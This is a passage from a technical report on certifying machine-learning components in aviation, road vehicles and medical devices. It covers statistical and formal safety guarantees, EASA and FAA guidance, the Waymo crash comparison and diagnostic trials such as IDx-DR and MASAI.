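The 99.68% is the share of images within the limits, not the probability of safe taxiing. If 0.32% of images exceed the limits and the camera takes ten images a second, the chance that at least one image exceeds them in 20 seconds could be up to 64% (200 × 0.32%). Exceeding the limits once need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies. To bound the chance of leaving the runway, Lin and colleagues would need to count whole runs rather than individual images.

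### Statistical guarantees in two steps

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that environmental uncertainty makes absolute guarantees infeasible. They propose a statistical guarantee that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the error probability is at most ε. Their two-step method analyzes the whole system and its learned components separately, and includes a formal way to transfer the components' guarantees to the system.

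For the component, they add a monitor that groups past inputs by the network's internal representation of them and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new input that falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects one that falls in a box of errors. The guarantee then needs two bounds:

- **Within a box:** the probability that the decision is wrong for a new input that falls there.
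- **Across all inputs:** the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether a new input belongs to one of the known boxes.

Bensalem and colleagues give a formula for each bound but leave combining the bounds to future work. A simple combination is possible but requires many test inputs. Suppose there are 100 accepting boxes, fixed in advance, and engineers want an error probability below 10⁻³ in every one. For all the bounds to hold together with 90% confidence, each must hold with 99.9% confidence, which takes about 6,900 fresh inputs per box with no errors. The total is about 690,000 inputs, and collecting enough for a rarely visited box would take far longer than for the others.

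In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) worked out every step from data to a statement about the system. As in the TaxiNet studies, they replace the camera and network with measured error rates, but they use a confidence interval for each rate instead of a single number. A model checker then finds the system's lowest probability of success across all rates within the intervals. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new data and calculate the probability that the error rates there still lie within the old intervals.

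Peper and colleagues tested this method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target despite noisy estimates of its position. In unchanged conditions, the calculated confidence that the old model still applied was between 65% and 78%. The confidence was zero in ten environments with a large added bias, where the vehicle succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The method therefore detected large changes, but the researchers left out smaller changes because they could not classify them conclusively.

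The guarantee was loose. In the unchanged environment, the model checker guaranteed only a 58% chance of success, although the vehicle succeeded every time and a direct count of successes supported a lower limit above 99%. The quoted confidence is also the median over all regions of the state space, so up to half of the regions may fit the model less well, and an accident may begin in one of them. Using the lowest value would be safer, but it can be close to zero where data are scarce.

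### A tested channel beside a possibly perfect one

Measurement can support a stronger safety claim when a second, much simpler channel can also keep the system safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed this arrangement in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Channel A is complex, and testing shows that it fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, and p_B is the probability that it has at least one.

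The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

Shared causes of failure usually rule out multiplying probabilities like this, as they do for a detector and its monitor. Here, however, p_B is the probability that B has a fault at all, which is settled before the aircraft takes off, rather than the probability that B fails on a particular demand. If p_A is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A fails on the next approach. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

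The runway detector can only be channel A, because it will inevitably miss some runways. Channel B could be the simple check of the reported position against an airport database. With p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating that bound by testing the two channels together would take about 3 million approaches.

The 0.01 figure also needs evidence. If the only evidence were a record of similar projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would require 98 projects, all fault-free. A machine-checked proof of the code is stronger evidence, but engineers may still have specified the wrong check.

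The argument covers only design faults, so engineers must add the probability that the navigation signal or the database is wrong. B must also be able to prevent every dangerous failure of A, and engineers must analyze B's unnecessary interventions separately.

In practice, nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and the same mistake may make both worse. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the engineers understood the landing requirements, in which case p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 0.01. If they misunderstood them, p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 0.5. The averages are 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.059, and their product is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But the correct calculation averages the products:

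0.9 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 0.5 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

This is more than four times the product of the averages and 51 times the original 10⁻⁶.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest representing this shared doubt as a single number C, the probability that a common misunderstanding defeats both channels. If the remaining doubts about the channels are independent, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B, where p_A and p_B are average values. If C is 10⁻⁴, the bound can't fall below 10⁻⁴, however good B is. An assessor who wants to claim 10⁻⁶ has to be almost certain that the requirements are right, and neither test runs nor a proof of the code can provide that certainty.

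### Holding the argument together

An applicant must show an authority how the proofs and measurements fit together. An assurance case is a structured written argument that links a safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published the best-known method for learned components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS).

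AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template argument that developers fill in with their own evidence. For verification, they can use tests, formal proofs or both. AMLAS doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two complete safety cases can differ greatly in strength.

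A short case for the landing system might claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches leave a safe corridor around the correct path. It could rest on four supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| If the position error stays below 20 metres, the aircraft stays in the corridor | Proof about the controller and a model of the aircraft | Ice or gusts beyond those in the model |
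| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches break the 20-metre limit | 29,956 recorded approaches without a violation | Developers chose the network using the same recordings |
| The recorded approaches represent real service | Comparison of weather, airports and times of day | A new airport, or glare from a solar farm |
| The network on board gives the same outputs as the tested one | Tests and error bounds on the flight computer | Engineers reduced the number format after testing |

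Only the claim about the corridor rests entirely on a proof. The third claim has the weakest evidence, because no comparison can cover a condition that nobody listed.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias, and that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

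The crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan in 2006 supports her concern. Its operators had a safety case, but the aircraft caught fire and all 14 people on board were killed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the task as paperwork.

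Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) responded to such problems in *Assurance 2.0*. They ask developers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record each one in the case with its answer. They also want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. Any gap must then appear as an explicit claim that a reviewer can challenge. In the table, for example, the conclusion would no longer follow without the third row.

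*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) advises against reducing confidence to a single number. It recommends that assessors separately judge the support for the case, the search for defeaters and the doubts that remain. Probability still helps with some parts, such as combining the confidence bounds from separate tests.

This answers Leveson's criticism only in part. A developer can make a safety case look thorough by listing weak objections and refuting them all. Objections are more convincing if they come from people who gain nothing from approval. Replacing the safety case with rules doesn't remove the bias either, because an applicant working through a checklist also wants to pass, and reviewers then have no written argument to check for gaps.

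### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to apply proof relative to a model far beyond aircraft components. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of advanced AI systems provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

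Critics accept that such proofs are possible but doubt what they show. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. He thinks that, for the threats that worry people most, nobody can build an accurate enough description or measure the starting conditions well enough. Checking whether a world model is accurate also requires experiments, with all their limits.

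In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an automatic braking system that uses a camera. They trained a small network to generate the image the camera would see at a given distance from an obstacle, with adjustable inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. They then connected the network's output to the braking system and tried to prove, for each of 10,000 small ranges of distance and speed, that the car would stop in time under every permitted condition.

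The method proved 4,677 of these ranges safe and found collisions in 3,498. The study's braking figures imply that even full braking from the start would not prevent a collision in about 32% of all cases, so the network did not cause most of the collisions. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 ranges had still not been fully analysed after 550 hours of computing on a graphics processor. The method settled every range on an older benchmark with grey images and a different image generator, where an earlier method had left 38% open.

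These proofs cover a complete loop of camera, network and car, which the pixel-by-pixel proofs could not. Yet Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantees hold for the generated images, and that nothing formal connects those images to a real camera. They trained and checked the image generator on images from a driving simulator. Its colour images scored 0.82 for similarity to simulated images not used in training, where 1 means identical. That score doesn't bound the chance that a real scene would make the braking system behave differently.

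Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to be inexact. It can include a range of possible behaviour wherever knowledge is incomplete, and a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. This helps if the contradiction appears early enough and the fallback works in the situation that the model got wrong. A wider range makes it harder to prove the system safe.

In the inequality for the landing system, the disputed term is P(U and A), the probability that the assumption holds and the approach is still unsafe. Without other evidence about their model, engineers would need as many flights to check it against real approaches as to test the whole landing system directly.

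Engineers usually have evidence about how an aircraft moves beyond their own tests of it. The equations of flight have been tested on many types of aircraft, and designers can add margins for wind and ice. Engineers can therefore be much more confident in a world model of the aircraft's motion during landing than one test campaign would justify. Models of what a camera sees, or of how people respond to an AI system, have no comparable record of testing, and the case for guaranteed safe AI depends on building one.

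## How aviation rules treat proof and test evidence

EASA, the European aviation authority, has described the evidence it wants for machine learning in a series of concept papers. These guide early applicants but aren't binding. The latest final version is Issue 02, from March 2024.

EASA's term for this evidence is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to errors in the learning process. The applicant must also show that the model is robust and that it generalises, meaning it performs well on data not used to train it.

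### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA joins two Vs into a W. The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests on the developers' computers. In the second V, developers turn that model into software or hardware for the aircraft and check that it still behaves the same way. For the runway detector, the stages would look like this:

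| Stage | Work on the runway detector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State the permitted failure probability and list ODD parameters such as visibility and camera blur | Requirements and ODD that experts have reviewed |
| Data management | Collect and label landing images, then split them into training, validation and test sets | Records of origin and labelling, and assessments of completeness and representativeness |
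| Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the training method and the acceptance levels | Documented choices and an anticipated generalisation bound |
| Training | Train candidate networks and compare them on the validation images | Training curves, validation scores and signs that training is repeatable |
| Learning process verification | Run the chosen network on the test images, with and without disturbances | Test performance, stability, robustness and a check of the bound |
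| Implementation | Convert the network for the flight computer | A list of every conversion and its effect, plus conventional software and hardware evidence |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Repeat the tests with the converted network | Evidence that the conversion preserved the network's properties |
| Verification of the verification | Check that the data and tests were adequate | Coverage of every requirement and every pair of ODD parameters |
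| Requirements verification | Check the detector within the whole system | Conventional system tests and analyses |

The detector's ODD can be narrower than the range of conditions in which the whole landing system works. For example, the system might operate in light fog by relying on other equipment, even if the detector's ODD excludes fog.

For safety-related uses, EASA wants a test set that shares no data with the training and validation sets and ideally consists of real data, with synthetic data to fill gaps. As an exception, developers may use only data from a high-fidelity model to test networks that imitate an existing algorithm or table. Following the MLEAP project, EASA expects that assessing completeness will take several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

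If the test results are poor, developers go back to the data or the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case they need a new one. For the runway detector, that could mean another 29,956 approaches.

Covering every pair of ODD parameters is a modest demand by comparison, and such tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once.

### A bound before training and a check afterwards

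In objective LM-04, EASA asks the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" while preparing for training. After training, under LM-14, the applicant uses the test set to check that those bounds hold. LM-04 gives no figure for the permitted margin or the confidence level.

EASA accepts that theory often can't supply a useful bound for a large neural network "without an unreasonable amount of training data". It doesn't rule out sharper bounds in future. For now, it points applicants to bounds calculated from test results, which don't depend on the complexity of the network but require a large test set.

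This alternative weakens the check in LM-14. With a theoretical bound, developers would predict a maximum error and then check whether errors on independent data stayed within it. If they derive the bound from the test data, they use the same images to set the bound and to check it.

The detector's developers could preserve some of the original purpose by committing, before training, to a target and a single final test. EASA doesn't state whether this would satisfy LM-04.

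LM-09 addresses the mismatch between errors per image and failures per approach by requiring applicants to feed the measured performance back into the safety assessment and explain any difference between the measures they used.

### Where EASA expects tests and where it expects proofs

LM-10 is the closest equivalent to DO-178C's tracing. Applicants verify the trained model against its requirements, preferably by testing, and confirm that test cases cover every requirement. This works well for a requirement such as "report no runway when the camera is covered", but no individual test case can confirm a requirement to miss fewer than one runway in 10,000.

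EASA separates stability from robustness. Under LM-11, developers examine the stability of the training method, for instance by replacing some images, adding labelling errors or starting from different random weights. Under LM-12, they check that small disturbances in the input, such as sensor noise, don't destabilise the trained model anywhere in the ODD. LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions, with test cases that include snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs designed to make the network fail.

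Under LM-13, EASA describes formal methods as promising but considers them limited to local evaluations, which are checks around individual inputs. It suggests using mixed-integer solvers to search for adversarial inputs that developers can add to the training data. These solvers can produce proofs, but this use only generates difficult tests.

EASA's description of formal methods as local fits camera networks, for which most proofs still concern small changes to particular images. For networks with few inputs, the description was already too cautious when it was published, because Katz and colleagues had proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over whole regions of possible encounters in 2017.

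EASA gives formal methods a larger role after training. Developers may change the network's number format, remove parts used only in training and compile the result for another processor. Under objective IMP-06, they must verify that these changes have not damaged the model's properties, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones.

Proof suits this task because the trained network is an exact specification for the version on board. Engineers can check whether the two versions' outputs are always within a stated tolerance of each other, without having to define a runway. But as described earlier, rounding errors can exceed the tolerance when engineers assume the worst case across a large network.

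Even when developers have proofs about a model, EASA considers requirements-based testing of the integrated model necessary, both on the flight computer and with representative connections to the sensors.

### A helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) works through the second V for a real design at Airbus Helicopters. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators add up the weights of the airframe, crew, fuel and payload, which gives a very conservative figure. The network estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Valot and colleagues assumed that a safety assessment would assign the network level C.

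Nobody can write down the correct weight as a formula in those 350 numbers. The requirements therefore set limits on average errors, together with some properties of the arithmetic:

| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error below 3% of maximum take-off weight | Test set of 2,110 samples | 1.9% |
| Average error in operation close to the test result, with 99% probability | Repeated resampling of the test errors | Below 2% |
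| A tiny change in the inputs, the size of a rounding step, moves the output by less than 0.001 | Tests on sampled inputs | Met with 16-bit integers and 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| Values inside the network stay within their permitted ranges | Proof by bound propagation | Holds for every permitted input |
| The version on board gives exactly the same output as the trained model | Comparison on the test set | Identical in 8 of 9 configurations |

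Some functions in the original network had no upper limit, so the proof required Valot and colleagues to replace them with functions that cut off values below 0 or above 1. If such a change reduces accuracy, developers have to continue training until the network meets its requirements again.

Valot and colleagues use "robustness" and "stability" more narrowly than EASA's objectives do. They use "robustness" to mean the absence of numerical overflow, whereas EASA's LM-13 concerns adverse conditions such as bad weather. Their "stability" covers rounding errors but not sensor noise. They state the stability requirement for all inputs but support it with samples, though bound propagation might have been able to prove it.

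For the average error, they drew 10,000 new samples from the recorded errors and measured how much the average varied. They also used a standard formula to calculate that 1,811 test samples would be enough. That formula gives about 18,400 with the published average error of 0.019 and a standard deviation of 0.05, unless those two figures use different scales. The resampling result doesn't depend on this calculation.

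An average error of 1.9% does not rule out rare large errors, such as 19% on one take-off in ten. Even if all 2,110 samples were independent and none had contained a dangerous error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of one would be 0.14% per take-off, 14 times the 10⁻⁴ per approach that Durand and colleagues set for their own level C component. A safety case for the estimator would need more data, or a warning system that tolerates an occasional wrong weight.

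The one configuration that failed the output comparison used a processor instruction that multiplies and adds with only one rounding. With a stricter compiler setting, the outputs matched. The comparison covers only the test inputs, but when every bit matches, the trained model's test results on those inputs also apply to the onboard version.

### The legal position in Europe

EASA can use its concept paper in individual projects before it has binding rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, it does so through special conditions and certification review items, documents that settle how one applicant will deal with a new issue. Several manufacturers had applied by 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its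 recent guidance, research and rule proposals but no approved system. The list covers EASA's own activities, so an approved system could exist without appearing in it.

The formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had yet to respond to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

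A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date, but the proposal had not been published by September.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

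EASA also presents the proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the main EU regulation on aviation safety. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EASA's timetable probably matters more for aircraft equipment, because the Act's requirements reach aviation through aviation rules.

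### The industry standard

Regulators usually leave detailed methods to industry standards, as they did with DO-178C. The standard for machine learning will have two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. The standard was not published by its June 2026 target. The new target is December 2026, and EUROCAE lists supporting information and worked use cases for June 2027.

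According to Valot and colleagues, the draft asks developers to define the ODD and set requirements for performance, stability and robustness. Developers then describe the trained model, including its structure and weights, so that software engineers can implement it. The component must meet its performance requirements on data outside both the training and test sets. The draft currently excludes unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

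Valot and colleagues found it unclear how these requirements connect to those in DO-178C. They treated the two sets as equal, so "average error below 3%" became an ordinary software requirement. This makes the implementation fairly conventional, but software engineers can only verify that requirement statistically.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the US regulator's decision to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA keeps existing procedures wherever they work, starts with less critical functions and expands as experience grows. It considers experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights suitable for gaining that experience.

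The FAA doesn't expect existing software standards to be enough for machine learning. Its page *Technical Discipline* states that assurance for machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA addresses what those standards don't cover through issue papers, each recording an agreement with a single applicant on how to show compliance.

Collins Aerospace used this process for its cruise-level adviser, a small network that recommends altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a function at level D, because the pilot makes every decision and bad advice carries little risk. It submitted three kinds of evidence:

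- A description of the network and its ODD.
- An account of the training data, how engineers collected them, and the tools and settings used in training.
- Test results for accuracy, reliability and the requirements of the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins recorded their agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. The agreement settles which evidence will count but does not approve a finished product. This is a favourable case because the algorithm the network replaces can serve as a reference.

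The two regulators therefore ask for similar material. They differ mainly in that a European applicant can read a long list of objectives in advance, while an American applicant negotiates the list. Nobody yet knows how to meet some of the European objectives. Negotiation suits a simple first project but gives the next developer less to plan with.

### Whether these rules can reach levels A and B

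EASA will not at first accept components that contain machine learning items at level A or B, because experience in service is limited and there is a lack of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning it will accept only level D, partly because the methods for generalisation bounds are even less mature for it. EASA intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

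One argument for eventually lifting the restriction is based on how authorities approve ordinary software. At level A, they require stricter procedures rather than a measured failure rate. Learning assurance could work the same way, with stricter requirements for data and verification at higher levels.

The comparison fails for a runway detector because it makes random errors however carefully engineers develop it. Better procedures can ensure that engineers measure the detector's error rate properly, but they don't make a rate of 10⁻⁴ acceptable where the aircraft needs 10⁻⁷.

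Components have better prospects of certification when the right answer is known, as with a network that copies a collision-avoidance table and has a safety net for its errors. The evidence for them is about correctness, as it is for conventional software, so the main argument against levels A and B doesn't apply. A wrong table would make them unsafe, but it would also make a program that reads the table directly unsafe.

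For perception, it is more realistic to assign the strictest requirement to other equipment. The interpretation of EASA's guidance matters here. The concept paper rules out reducing the assurance level "for items within AI/ML constituents", where a constituent is the model and the conventional processing around it. That sentence doesn't by itself prevent engineers from assigning the whole constituent a lower level because an independent monitor outside it catches dangerous errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues read EASA's position more broadly, as giving a component no credit merely because it belongs to a larger system.

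The difference affects the runway detector because its level C rating relies partly on the conventional subsystems around it. If EASA gave no credit for that protection, the detector might be assigned a level that EASA doesn't yet accept.

EASA's proposed Issue 03 may open another route by lowering the required assurance level one step for systems that make flying safer overall, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). A dedicated EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Some functions that now require level B could qualify at level C.

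A lower level would not make the component fail less often. The applicant would have to show that the component prevents more accidents than it causes, and both numbers may be small and hard to measure. For a runway detector that warns pilots about a wrong approach, the applicant would need data on how often pilots make that mistake and how often they would heed the warning. EASA's draft also allows what the blog post calls "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. Because pilots would not see the warnings on those flights, the data could show how often the detector fails but would provide little evidence about how pilots respond to it.

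## How road vehicles and medical devices are approved on test evidence

Neural networks control driverless taxis that carry passengers in several American cities, and clinics use them to screen for eye disease and breast cancer. Nobody has proved these networks correct, but regulators allow their use based on tests, audits of the developers and records of past use. Regulators can do this because many of the relevant failures happen often enough to count, and because researchers can also measure how often human drivers and doctors make mistakes.

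### Three acceptance criteria

| Criterion | Example | What developers have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute failure probability | Aviation's limits per flight hour | The component's own failure rate |
| No worse than a human or an existing product | A driverless car compared with a competent driver | Two failure rates, under the same conditions |
| Benefit outweighs harm | A new kind of diagnostic test | How often the device helps and how often it harms |

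The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the second and third criteria. Most devices that use machine learning reach the US market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For a new kind of device, the FDA weighs probable benefits against probable risks. The third criterion can justify an error rate that would be unacceptable in a landing system, since a screening test that wrongly flags some healthy people may still save lives overall.

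Whichever criterion applies, ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, about 300 independent cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and a busy clinic could collect them in weeks. The US has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with the same confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developers need 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

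### From mileage estimates to crash records

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out such distances in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They imagined 100 driverless cars travelling day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, and asked how long the fleet would need to support three claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
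|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no such event | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

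The last row also assumes that developers want an 80% chance of success. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

Ten years later, one fleet has covered enough miles to settle the question for injuries. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

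| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exactly known and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

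The human crash rates used for comparison with Waymo's come from police crash records and traffic counts. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the fleet had covered 56.7 million miles.

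Some weaknesses in the comparison have little effect on the result. For example, Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction is still 74%. The count of 3 serious crashes may be too low because crashes with a missing police report don't count as serious, but even if it were 6, the reduction would still be about 90%.

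A stronger objection is that the human average includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it without matching a sober, attentive driver. Waymo points out that nobody has mileage figures for attentive drivers alone. The results also cover city streets without appreciable snow, don't adjust for time of day, and pool every software version since the service began.

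The figures also don't apply to other companies. US firms must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* from IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other firms' crash rates.

The question remains open for deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths during the test. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately.

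All these miles came after release, so they could not have justified the first driverless trip. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority has to approve a driving system before it enters service, although some states require permits. Waymo bases each release on its own safety case and later uses the crash record to check that process.

### What the driving standards require

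Car makers have long used ISO 26262 to deal with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A learned component can cause a crash without such a fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases, which it calls functional insufficiencies. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, divides them into inadequate specifications, such as one that omits a scenario nobody foresaw, and inadequate implementations, such as a sensor whose range is too short in certain weather.

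Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and search for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and driving. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar thinking to the AI component itself. Developers derive safety requirements for it, justify their training and test data, verify the trained model, monitor it in service and combine the evidence into an assurance argument. UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It calls for a safety case that independent assessors review, and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case is no longer true. For example, if the case assumes that the car misses at most one cyclist in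 100,000, developers need a way to detect a higher miss rate.

None of these standards sets a permitted crash rate. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closer, with a footnote that suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The JRC says the number comes from EU-wide accident data. Manufacturers may choose another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

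Demonstrating a fatality rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours of driving without a death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total. The JRC therefore accepts indirect estimates. Manufacturers can simulate scenarios and weight them by how often they occur, or replay recorded trips with new software. They can also split a failure into several insufficiencies that must coincide and measure each separately, if they can show that the insufficiencies are sufficiently independent.

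The European rules also require specific tests. A car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. These tests can expose a bad system but can't confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷.

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations on automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including simulators) and continuous monitoring after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach that relies more on the manufacturer's processes, safety case and monitoring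 than on tests with strict pass marks.

There is still no settled way for a manufacturer to show that its system matches a competent driver. A British proposal from May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the competent-driver concept and allow them to use either a model of a reference driver or a description of good driving behaviour. Delegates were still revising the guidance in September.

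The rules are also not yet in force everywhere they are meant to apply. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries that approve vehicle types before sale six months to object. The regulation for those countries counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, rather than within about a month as UN News expected.

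### Validating a diagnostic model

Developers of a diagnostic model first lock it by fixing its weights and the score at which it reports disease. They then test it on patients from clinics that supplied no training data and compare its results with a more reliable diagnosis. This comparison gives the model's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag.

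*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7% (95% interval 88.3% to 92.7%) against a target of 82.5%. The FDA authorised the device in 2018, although, given the interval, the true sensitivity could be a few points below the target.

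That interval is wide because only about 200 participants had the disease, and participants without it add nothing to an estimate of sensitivity. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 people with the disease. If 1% of patients have it, developers must test about 13,800 people or deliberately recruit more who are ill. The second option is cheaper, but the recruits may have more obvious disease than the patients the device will be used on in practice.

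An accuracy test also doesn't show what happens when doctors use the model. The Swedish MASAI trial examined this for breast screening, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system scored the X-rays first, and usually only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists.

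| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

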